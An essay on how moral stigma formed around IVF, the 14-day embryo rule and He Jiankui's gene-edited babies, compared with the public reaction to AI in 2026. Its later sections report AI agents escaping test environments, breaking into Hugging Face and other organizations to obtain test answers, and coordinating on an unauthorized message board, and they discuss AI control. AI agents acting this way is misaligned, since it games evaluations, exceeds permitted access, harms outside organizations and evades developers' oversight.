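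Not everyone shared this alarm. In a Gallup poll taken within weeks of the birth, about 60 percent of Americans favoured IVF. Franklin writes that in 1982 it was still unclear whether most of the British public or Parliament supported it. In 2024, 82 percent of Americans told Gallup that IVF was morally acceptable, but only about half said the same of destroying leftover embryos. IVF accounted for 2.6 percent of US births in 2023, or about 96,000 babies, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026).

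So a sudden, recognizable jump does not always produce a lasting stigma. Infertile couples wanted IVF, and most of the children were healthy, contrary to the most frightening predictions. But anti-abortion campaigners and worried scientists kept the argument going for years. The British government set up an inquiry in 1982, and Parliament passed a law in 1990, twelve years after the first IVF birth. In the arithmetic model, by contrast, a shock wears off within a step or two, leaving little time to legislate.

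### The 14-day rule

The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired the inquiry. All sixteen members of her committee supported IVF, but seven eventually dissented over embryo research. An embryo develops continuously, so it was hard to say where research should stop. "There really isn't a point at which the embryo becomes special," said Jenny Croft, the committee's secretary, as quoted in Prospect's *Should the 14 day limit on embryo research be extended*.

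In 1984 the committee recommended a limit of 14 days. A US government report had also suggested 14 days in 1979, according to the Baker Institute (2022), a policy centre at Rice University, but the limit never became US law. At about 14 days a furrow called the primitive streak appears, marking the future axis of the body, and after that the embryo can no longer split into identical twins. Progress Educational Trust's *Should we extend the 14 day period for cultivating human embryos* calls twinning an odd reason for the rule, since no research embryo will become a person. It also says many people wrongly think the limit marks the start of the nervous system. This confusion has done the rule little harm. A limit can hold because everyone recognizes it, even if it marks no great physical difference, as Schelling argued about limits in war.

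Warnock admitted that the number could have been slightly different. She wanted a number because people can argue about an embryo's stage of development, whereas "everyone can count up to 14", as quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*. The 1990 law uses both a stage and a number. It bans keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears, and it treats the streak as having appeared by the end of day 14, whatever the embryo looks like, so an inspector only has to compare two dates.

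Franklin describes the law as a bargain in which scientists could continue their research if they accepted strict supervision and criminal penalties. The bargain gave them a reason to defend the limit. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British research centre, points out that Parliament's other option in 1990 was to ban embryo research altogether.

For 26 years the 14-day rule barely restricted scientists, because they could not keep embryos alive for nearly that long. In 2016 researchers grew them for 13 days, and calls for a longer limit followed. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, stopped prohibiting the growth of embryos past 14 days. It asked for public discussion and special review before any such research, and it continued to rule out pregnancies with gene-edited embryos. The UK's fertility regulator recommended a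 28-day limit in 2024, as Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reported. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics proposed 30 days, so that researchers could study the early formation of organs and perhaps learn to prevent some miscarriages.

The ethicist Anna Smajdor, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, asks whether the 14-day rule was ever a moral constraint, since scientists began calling for an extension as soon as they could use one. She also points out that the public hears about the benefits of the research from the people who want to do it. Her doubt about the rule applies to AI companies' capability thresholds too, because the companies wrote them when their models were still well short of reaching them, and a limit is untested until it stops someone from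 doing something.

Scientists have been able to reach the limit since 2016, though, and Parliament has not moved it, so the rule has passed a fairly serious test. The Nuffield Council wants to replace the current number with another fixed one, partly because members of the public in its discussions asked for a clear legal limit. If Parliament agrees, the limit will have moved once in more than 35 years, whereas Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated research at least four times in two years. Parliament could extend the limit again when techniques improve, but each extension would need a public argument and a vote.

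Researchers have also found a way around the rule. In 2023 a team in Israel used stem cells to grow structures that closely resembled a 14-day-old embryo. The team had not fertilized an egg, so rules about embryos did not clearly apply.

### What He Jiankui did

By 2018 fertility medicine had moved a long way in small steps. In 1990 doctors in London reported the first pregnancies after screening embryos for inherited disease. In 2015 the British Parliament approved mitochondrial donation, which replaces faulty mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy) with a donor's. Girls born this way can pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA to their own children, but the government had adopted a definition of genetic modification that excluded the technique. Also in 2015, Chinese scientists reported using the gene-editing tool CRISPR on embryos that could not have developed into babies.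 In 2016 the British regulator allowed a team to edit healthy embryos that nobody would implant.

Expert opinion was also becoming more permissive. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials of heritable gene editing might one day be acceptable for serious diseases. In July 2018 the Nuffield Council called such editing "morally permissible" if it was safe, according to BioEdge's *UK bioethics thinktank endorses germline modification*. Anyone applying the doubters' argument that summer might have predicted a mild reaction to the first gene-edited baby.

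He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had already recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. His team fertilized the women's eggs and used CRISPR to try to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV commonly uses to enter cells. Doctors then implanted some of the embryos. In November 2018, after journalists found records of the trial, He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born.

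The reaction came within days. More than 100 Chinese scientists signed a letter calling the experiment crazy, and the organizers of an international summit on gene editing, where He was about to speak, called it irresponsible. The Chinese government ordered him to stop, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) that the court also convicted two colleagues and that a third edited baby had been born. According to Reuters' *Chinese court sentences 'gene-editing' scientist to three years in prison*, Xinhua also reported that the group had forged ethical review documents. The court closed the trial to the public, so outsiders can't examine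 most of the evidence. China later made implanting a gene-edited embryo a specific crime.

### Why this step drew condemnation

Other scientists had already edited embryos, so He Jiankui's main addition was a pregnancy. The reaction to a later experiment shows how much that mattered. In 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported editing human embryos with a more precise technique called base editing, but did not implant them. In Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*, the biomedical engineer Krishanu Saha calls this a major ethical difference from He's work. Some scientists criticized Egli's team, partly because the embryos had no disease to correct, but Nature published the study that September and Egli kept his laboratory.

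Implantation is a clear line because a doctor either places an embryo in a womb or doesn't. Its consequences are also hard to undo, since an edited child can pass the changes on. But the line is not easy to police. Several American scientists knew about He's plans, and nobody raised a public alarm before the births.

Unlike a hot week, the births could also be blamed on one person, a named scientist whose decision affected particular children. His secrecy and the forged documents made it easy to see him as a wrongdoer, even for people who were open to gene editing in principle.

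The medical case was weak as well. Fertility clinics can already wash sperm to keep a father's HIV from infecting the mother or child, and He's team did this. The editing was meant to protect the girls from catching HIV later in life, which people can avoid in other ways. In one twin, it altered only one of the two copies of the gene, so it probably gave her little protection.

The first IVF birth was also sudden, with a named team and an identifiable child. But Louise Brown's mother had been unable to conceive because her fallopian tubes were blocked, and no agreed rule forbade the treatment. By contrast, the organizers of a 2015 summit had declared heritable editing irresponsible until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it. Critics of He Jiankui could therefore condemn him for breaking an existing standard.

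| Step | Did it aim at a birth? | Existing limits | Medical purpose | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First IVF birth, 1978 | Yes | Little regulation | Treating infertility | Celebration and alarm, then wide acceptance |
| Mitochondrial donation, approved in the UK in 2015 | Yes | Parliament changed the law first | Avoiding serious disease | Objections, then licensed use |
| He Jiankui's experiment, 2018 | Yes | Scientists had called it irresponsible, and Chinese rules forbade it | Weak | Condemnation and prison |
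| Columbia's embryo editing, 2026 | No | An informal understanding among US academics | None for the embryos themselves | Criticism, then publication in Nature |

Mitochondrial donation is the most useful comparison, because it also led to births and heritable changes. Its supporters argued for it publicly for years and obtained permission before anyone in Britain used it. That suggests the stigma depended on He's conduct as well as on heritable change. But one case can't show how much each feature mattered, because his experiment combined them.

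### Companies that want to edit embryos

Several companies are now testing whether a more careful version of He Jiankui's experiment would escape the stigma. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) that her new company wanted to do this "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". The bioethicist Hank Greely criticized Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things, telling Stein (2025) that in reproduction "the things you are breaking are babies".

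Tie's company, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. Her next company, Origin Genomics, says it does only research and will work only in the United States. Undark also describes Preventive, which has reportedly considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates, and Bootstrap Bio, which wants genetic technology to become as unremarkable as eyeglasses. At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, California, Max Berry of the company Nucleostream said that with enough funding someone could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Three professional societies estimated that the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade.

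Safety is still a serious obstacle. Most of the embryos in the Columbia study were mosaics, meaning their cells did not all have the same DNA. Doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so they can't be sure what DNA the rest contain. Štěpán Jeřábek, the study's first author, said in IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) that many safety questions need answers before anyone considers using these methods clinically.

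The companies also have to explain why patients need embryo editing when clinics can screen embryos. Suppose both parents carry one faulty copy of a gene, and a child becomes ill only after inheriting two. Each embryo then has a 1 in 4 chance of having the disease. With five embryos, the chance that all of them have it is

(1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024

or about 0.1 percent, so screening will almost always find a healthy one. Editing is needed mainly when every embryo would inherit the disease, for example because both parents have it themselves. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that this applied to fewer than a dozen US births a year. The number is higher elsewhere, and there may be thousands of such couples in sub-Saharan Africa because of sickle cell disease. Berry draws a blunter conclusion, that the real use of the technology is enhancement, such as taller or smarter children.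 Critics of the medical argument have long suspected this.

A passage of about 100 words in US spending bills still blocks the companies by stopping the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos. Congress has included it every year for about a decade, and Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that it has "held a line". But the ban would lapse if Congress left it out once, so opponents of embryo editing have to get it renewed every year. The Broad Institute, which licenses important CRISPR patents, also forbids its licensees to use them for heritable changes in humans.

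Public opinion is a weaker safeguard against gene-edited babies than the reaction to He Jiankui might suggest. In a 2020 Pew survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country approved of changing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth. Yet in 16 of those countries, majorities called research on gene editing a misuse of technology. People's answers depend on how the question describes the technology, and neither result amounts to a taboo.

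Laws against implantation are holding, and nobody has publicly reported another gene-edited baby since He's three, but disapproval of embryo editing has weakened. Companies now openly seek investors for work that would have been hard to defend in 2019, and He Jiankui has left prison and vowed to resume his research. Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in US academic laboratories and that the Columbia team may have broken it. She fears that this "opens the floodgates" to enhancement. Egli replied that his experiment had revealed toxic effects, which would be unjustifiable without a medical need. Even debating embryo editing may help make it respectable. When the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, invited Tie to a public debate, the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur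 and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* asked whether the institute was normalizing both her and the technology.

### Clinics and data centres

AI lacks several of the conditions that help keep limits on embryo editing in place. Few people have a strong medical reason to want an edited embryo, while more than a billion people use AI. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, shows that a large benefit doesn't always overcome a social norm. Opposition has held back nuclear power and research on cooling the planet artificially, though both could be worth enormous sums. But AI Impacts adds that it was often unclear who could have collected those gains. AI companies, by contrast, already collect large revenues from their models and expect to earn more from stronger ones.

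An embryo also has to pass through a fertility clinic, where staff can lose their professional licences and, in Britain, a regulator inspects the records. AI developers need no comparable licence to train a more powerful model, and training includes no act as distinctive as implantation. AI Impacts notes that a data centre training an AI may be hard to distinguish from one updating a search engine. A legislature could define a forbidden training run by its size, much as Warnock's committee set a limit in days, but inspectors would need access to the computers to enforce the ban.

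The embryo rules also had much more time to become established than Anthropic's scaling policy did. Warnock's committee proposed its limit 32 years before scientists could grow embryos long enough to reach it, so the rule was already familiar when it began to restrict research. Anthropic's policy was 20 months old when the company switched on its ASL-3 safeguards.

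## The 2026 AI agent incidents and the public reaction

In 2023 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller predicted that people would turn against AI research because AI would harm or frighten them in many different ways. He thought this would happen even without an offence as clear as the creation of gene-edited babies, for which opponents could condemn one scientist. His prediction had its first serious trial in 2026, when AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other organizations' computers.

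### Miller's forecast

*A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (Miller, 2023) discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person. Miller argued that films and novels had already taught most people to fear AI, so campaigners would not have to create a stigma from nothing. He expected lost jobs, sexual uses of AI and violence committed with its help to connect the old fears to real products.

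Miller expected the stigma to drive researchers out of AI and into work that didn't shame them. Investors would shun AI companies, as many already shun tobacco and gambling. Landlords, banks and computing suppliers would refuse to deal with the industry. Governments would find it easier to ban work that the public already considered evil, as they had with chemical weapons after the First World War and human cloning in the 1990s. His forecast runs to 2043, so events in 2026 can support it but can't yet refute it.

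Some of Miller's readers doubted that a stigma could survive AI's benefits. They argued that companies could profit from even slightly better AI, and that some government would probably decide its national security required AGI. One reader thought people would blame only the firm that made a repellent product, since so many respectable AI companies would also condemn it. Another pointed out that opposition had slowed nuclear power and some genetic engineering without stigmatizing nuclear scientists or geneticists. Miller replied that the benefits of AGI were speculative and that a stigma would make the public doubt them.

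Like the doubters, these critics predict that no stigma will form, but for a different reason. They think people may well see a step worth condemning and keep using AI anyway because they like it. If no stigma forms, the small size of the steps may have contributed little to that outcome.

### From the breach to the resignation

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test OpenAI had set them. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had carried it out. A company spokesperson called it "an unprecedented incident" in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

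About a week later, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three organizations during testing. Both companies paused some of their evaluations while they added monitoring, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

Many people dismissed the breach. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the replies its columnist received after posting about it on the social network Bluesky. Some called the breach a marketing stunt by a company that needed investors. Others said that software has no intentions, or that the models were only imitating science fiction in their training data. Replies to one columnist are a poor sample of public opinion, but they fit Scott Alexander's fear that no AI behavior would seem scary once a real AI had done it.

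The technology industry also treated an event that might have discredited powerful AI as a reason to spread it more widely. Hugging Face had been unable to defend itself with the leading American models, because their safeguards limited their use in cybersecurity, and had turned to Chinese models. Within days, the chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organizations to share open security tools.

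Some insiders were alarmed. That July, an open letter urged the US government to back tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. More than 1,100 people who worked at leading AI companies signed it, among them OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, published by Astral Codex Ten in late July, mentioned a conspiracy theory that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind an open letter, so the suspicion of marketing extended to warnings too.

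METR, the testing organization, investigated the breach and found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Earlier accounts had suggested one or two. About 1,200 agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. Further disclosures followed in early September, including one about an attack on a software repository that predated the Hugging Face attack.

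On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of that happening within a decade above 10 percent. Another Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

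Politicians responded within two days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and that a former British Treasury minister wanted an international treaty on superintelligence. Josh Hawley, another Republican senator, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and reportedly called OpenAI's handling of it "reckless".

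Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act earlier that month. According to Newton's *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026), the bill would ban companies from developing superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and instruct the government to seek international agreements. It has not become law, and President Trump opposes slowing AI down because he thinks China would gain an advantage.

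### What the polls measured

Polls from that autumn appear to show a backlash against AI. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre, interviewed 2,140 US adults between 24 and 28 September. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that 64 percent thought AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans answered "too fast".

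Quinnipiac University asked Americans in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which allows a comparison that a single poll taken after the incidents would not. Between the two polls, two companies lost control of their agents and Coxon's post reached a very large audience. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 53 percent expected more harm and 34 percent more good, and described this as little changed since March.

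Opinion about AI in daily life could stay the same while opinion about catastrophe changed, so this comparison doesn't rule out a shift. In the September poll, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when Quinnipiac asked the same people whether they worried more about people using AI to do harm or autonomous AI agents doing harm, 52 percent chose people and 33 percent chose agents, even after a summer of stories about agents.

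Many people had a more immediate worry about jobs. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing jobs to AI, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to protect workers, roughly as many as wanted it to keep AI under human control.

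People's answers on what companies should do depended on the options they were given. When Quinnipiac offered four, 30 percent chose "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" and 47 percent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but were also optimistic about what AI could do for science.

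Voters took a harder line on superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The results are compatible, because someone can enjoy a chatbot, want its makers to slow down, and think they should never build something far more intelligent than people. Only the last of these attitudes resembles the stigma that opponents of superintelligence hope for, and it concerns building superintelligence, which most people have never seen anyone do.

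### Why data centres drew more opposition than capability

Americans had found AI data centres easier to oppose. In March 2026 Gallup asked 1,000 adults about building one in their area. Dejan's *Invisible AI* reports that 71 percent were against it. Of all respondents, 48 percent were strongly against it and 7 percent were strongly in favour. Later polls found similar or slightly higher opposition, which made local data centres less popular than local nuclear plants.

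The public can oppose a data centre more easily than a rise in a model's ability to write software or plan an attack. A data centre has an address and an owner, and a public official can usually refuse it permission. Its neighbours can see it going up and ask who will pay for the extra electricity. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Lichtenberg cites, 77 percent were worried about higher electricity rates. A rise in a model's abilities happens out of public view, on a date few people know, and there is no hearing at which they can object.

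This opposition has had practical effects. The group Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. The count combines cancelled and postponed projects, so it doesn't show how much computing power the industry lost. That summer, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction.

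Many of the complaints are about electricity and location rather than powerful AI itself. A company could answer them by paying for its own electricity or building somewhere else, and then train the same model. Moving the data centre to another county would do little for someone who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone. Opponents of superintelligence may still find the campaign useful, because it raises the cost of computing power and brings together people who already distrust the companies.

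### Why Coxon's post travelled so far

Other insiders, some better known than Coxon, had issued similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril.

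| Date | Warning | Reported reach | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Hinton leaves Google | No comparable count | ChatGPT was five months old |
| May 2024 | Leike leaves OpenAI | 6.1 million views | Little organized opposition to data centres |
| February 2026 | Sharma leaves Anthropic | About 1 million views in 48 hours | Opinion on data centres was turning |
| July 2026 | More than 1,100 AI employees sign a letter | No comparable count | The breach of Hugging Face had just come to light |
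| September 2026 | Coxon leaves Anthropic | 169 million views in five days | A summer of incidents, and majorities against local data centres |

The last figure comes from the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), which puts Coxon's reach at 28 times Leike's. Views are a rough measure of reach, because one person can account for several and many people scroll past a post without reading it. X may also have promoted posts differently in 2024 and 2026. Even so, a gap this large needs explaining, since Coxon was a junior figure and his argument was not new.

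The strongest reaction came seven weeks after OpenAI's announcement, on a day when nobody revealed a new ability. If people had been reacting to the breach of Hugging Face as a sudden jump, the reaction should have been strongest in July, and the arithmetic model would then predict a decline. The employees' letter came much sooner after the breach and had far more senior signatories, but it didn't cause a similar reaction. METR's findings had renewed attention to the story less than two weeks before Coxon resigned, which may have helped. The incidents probably made his warning more believable but weren't enough to spread it.

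Lichtenberg puts more weight on anger over data centres. He writes that polling from three sources, including Gallup, showed opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026, just as Sharma was resigning. Gallup's polling is weak evidence for this because Gallup first asked about local data centres in March and had no earlier answers to compare. Also, if 71 percent already opposed a local data centre in March, the public was ready to react by the time the employees' letter appeared in July. Anger over data centres may have been necessary for such a large reaction, but something else must have triggered it.

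People had been uneasy for longer than that. In May the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *The growing AI backlash* that he was seeing new signs of hostility to AI almost every day. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily told The Atlantic, in *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), that twenty years of experience with technology had left many Americans unconvinced they would be among the winners from AI. The flat Quinnipiac result fits this account. If most people already expected harm in March, Coxon didn't have to persuade them of it, and their earlier quiet didn't show that they were content, any more than the silence about hot weather had.

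Support from colleagues made it somewhat harder to dismiss Coxon's warning as marketing. He also told Axios' *Scoop* that he had left Anthropic two months before he would have received any of its shares, so he could not profit by making the company sound powerful, though he still had shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares made him more credible, but Hubinger's endorsement can't have been decisive on its own, because Hubinger had issued such warnings for years. Few people outside his field noticed when he guessed in a 2022 talk that an AI which thought it could kill us would do so, whereas his post in September 2026 drew 41 million views.

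This suggests that part of the answer lies in how attention spreads. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it to others. An information cascade has a similar effect even among people who reason carefully. Imagine that everyone privately receives a hint about whether AI is dangerous, and that each hint is right 60 percent of the time. The first two people get alarming hints and tell everyone that they are worried. The third gets a reassuring hint. If the odds started out even, that person should now put the odds that AI is dangerous at

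(0.6/0.4)² × (0.4/0.6) = 1.5

or 60 percent, and so joins the first two. The fourth person learns nothing from the third, who would have joined in either way, and therefore faces the same calculation. A million people could end up agreeing on the strength of two hints. If AI were safe, the chance that the first two hints would both be alarming is still 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent.

A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's reach is not evidence that he is right or wrong. But a cascade does explain why a nearly identical message can fail in February and succeed in September. The views came in a burst, with more than 100 million overnight, 159 million by 10 September, and only 10 million more over the next three days.

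The best explanation is that people were already uneasy and a cascade happened to start in September. But a cumulative threshold would also produce a large reaction to a small event, such as one more resignation. A cascade ends when people find something else to talk about, whereas a reaction to the total should last as long as the total keeps growing. Polls in late September and October still showed high concern, but concern was already high before Coxon resigned, so the polls can't show which explanation is right.

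### Whether this is stigma

A stigma requires moral disapproval, not just worry. Research led by the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), provides some evidence of moral opposition to AI. Her team analysed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found slightly more moral language about AI than about genetically modified food or vaccines. The sharpest rise in moral language about AI came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. That counts against the idea that AI's progress offers no moment for people to react to, although the study measured journalists' language rather than readers' beliefs.

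The team also surveyed representative samples of Americans. Most people who opposed AI said they would still oppose it if it proved safe and beneficial, which psychologists treat as a mark of moral conviction. People with stronger moral objections used AI much less, even when it would have helped them. People who condemned one use of AI tended to condemn the others, from art to romantic companions. The science students in the earlier survey, by contrast, often accepted AI for one task and rejected it for another.

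But a majority of opponents may still be a small part of the public. In a hypothetical case where 30 percent of people opposed AI and 60 percent of those opponents could not be persuaded, committed opponents would make up 18 percent of the public. Michael Inzlicht, who supervised the research, stresses in his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026) that the people who moralize AI are a minority, however loud. Vaccines and genetically modified food similarly have fierce moral opponents but remain very widely used.

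Many people buy from companies they dislike, so AI companies can face disapproval even with more than a billion users. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet this distrust has done those leaders little harm. After Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and went on building more powerful models. If developing superintelligence were already shameful, a chief executive could hardly accept most of Coxon's accusation and easily keep his job.

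Miller's four pressure points allow a more exact comparison with what he predicted.

| What AI research needs | What Miller expected | The position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | Researchers leave a disgraced profession | A few prominent resignations, while some of those who share the fears stay |
| Money | Investors avoid AI companies on moral grounds | Anthropic, valued at $965 billion in September, prepares to sell shares to the public |
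| Suppliers | Landlords, banks and others refuse to deal with the industry | Local opponents block or delay data centres, often over costs to residents |
| Law | Governments ban work that the public considers evil | A bill for a ban, and investigations of particular incidents |

Only the supplier row shows much practical pressure, and the motive there is mostly different from the one Miller described. He was also partly wrong about the trigger. He expected outrage to come mainly from people misusing AI and played down the chance that safety engineers would overlook an obvious danger, but in 2026 companies lost control of their own agents during their own tests. His 2023 forecast about the general mood, that fears of extinction and job loss would combine with distrust of the industry, had largely come true by 2026.

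Some campaigners want to turn that mood into a ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and others signed it. Miller goes further, urging people to stigmatize AGI developers directly. He wants "just the right amount" of stigma, enough to pause the work for decades but not so much that anyone attacks a researcher. Public anger seems hard to control that precisely.

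The 2025 statement is conditional, as is the answer that 30 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents chose. A taboo has no such conditions, and nobody says that using nuclear weapons will be acceptable once enough experts agree. A conditional rule can still give people something to enforce, as the 2015 summit's conditions did for He Jiankui's critics. But the call for a ban on superintelligence has no equivalent of embryo implantation, an act that would show everyone that a company had ignored it.

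The 2026 incidents might have given AI a stigma, but people disagreed about what had gone wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, regard the breaches as mainly a security failure. They argue that OpenAI could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face with known methods of restricting and monitoring agents, which researchers call AI control. They want laws that make companies liable for what their agents do and standards for how companies organize safety work. Many AI safety researchers think instead that the agents' behaviour shows a deeper failure to give models the right goals, and that this failure will become more dangerous as the models improve.

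These readings imply different targets for blame. If the fault was negligence, people should condemn careless testing, and a careful company may go on to build something stronger, much as NASA went on flying shuttles after Challenger. But careful testing is no excuse if the fault lies in building systems that nobody knows how to control. Kapoor and Narayanan have a good case about the July breach, since better containment would have stopped it. However, they admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they accept that control will need further research as agents become more capable. Their argument therefore explains the July breach well but offers less reassurance about future incidents.

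Kapoor and Narayanan also reverse the doubters' argument. The agents misbehaved, and the public heard about it, while the agents were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from able to do serious harm. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the reaction to these relatively small harms as "fierce". If AI had gone straight from harmless to catastrophic, there would have been no minor disaster to learn from. Although gradual progress can dull people's reactions, it also exposes them to early failures that they can react to.

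### Anthropic's delay

In November, Anthropic decided to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, the clearest case of a leading developer slowing down after the summer's events. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He had already called for the industry to "pace the frontier" by mid-September, soon after Coxon resigned, so public pressure may have made the decision easier. But Anthropic's staff had worried about these dangers since its founding, and the delay followed the company's own finding that AI was speeding up its research.

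*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that Anthropic's six-week pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the pause's length. The estimate comes from a model, not a measurement, but a small delay is plausible because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the pause and its competitors had made no matching promise.

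The estimate helps correct the impression left by the view counts. Miller predicted that moral pressure would slow AGI by depriving the whole field of people and money. One company's voluntary pause changes little while its rivals carry on, even if all its employees feel the pressure. The delay may matter more as a precedent, since other companies would now find it harder to argue that no leading developer can risk waiting.

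### Signs of habituation

Rogue agents attracted more attention as incidents accumulated through the summer, which suggests that people were not getting used to them. Many people scoffed at the first disclosure in July, and the subject reached its largest audience in September, after several more. Newton, who had seen warnings about AI come and go for years, wrote on 10 September that public sentiment was moving in only one direction.

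Politicians also treated the incidents as a series. Hawley asked OpenAI about Hugging Face and about "other incidents of AI models going rogue". Sanders argued for his bill by saying that a frightening new story appeared nearly every day. Frequent damage had come to seem routine at NASA, but Sanders cited the frequency of AI failures as a reason for a ban. He already opposed the companies, though, and repetition may have affected less engaged people differently.

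The public reaction after September is less clear. By 8 October there were enough cases for a live dashboard, Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026), which sorts incidents by company, technique and date. Security specialists keep similar lists of ordinary data breaches, which rarely shock anyone now, so the dashboard could mark the point at which rogue agents became another routine security problem. It could equally stop people from judging each incident in isolation.

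To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to count the coverage of each incident, allow for its severity, and separate old news from new. Many of the autumn's disclosures concerned things that agents had done before or during the summer, and a late report of a minor breach might get little attention just because of its timing and small scale. Polls that repeated the same question every month would also help. The AP-NORC and CBS polls came within three weeks of Coxon's post, too soon to show whether the alarm would last.
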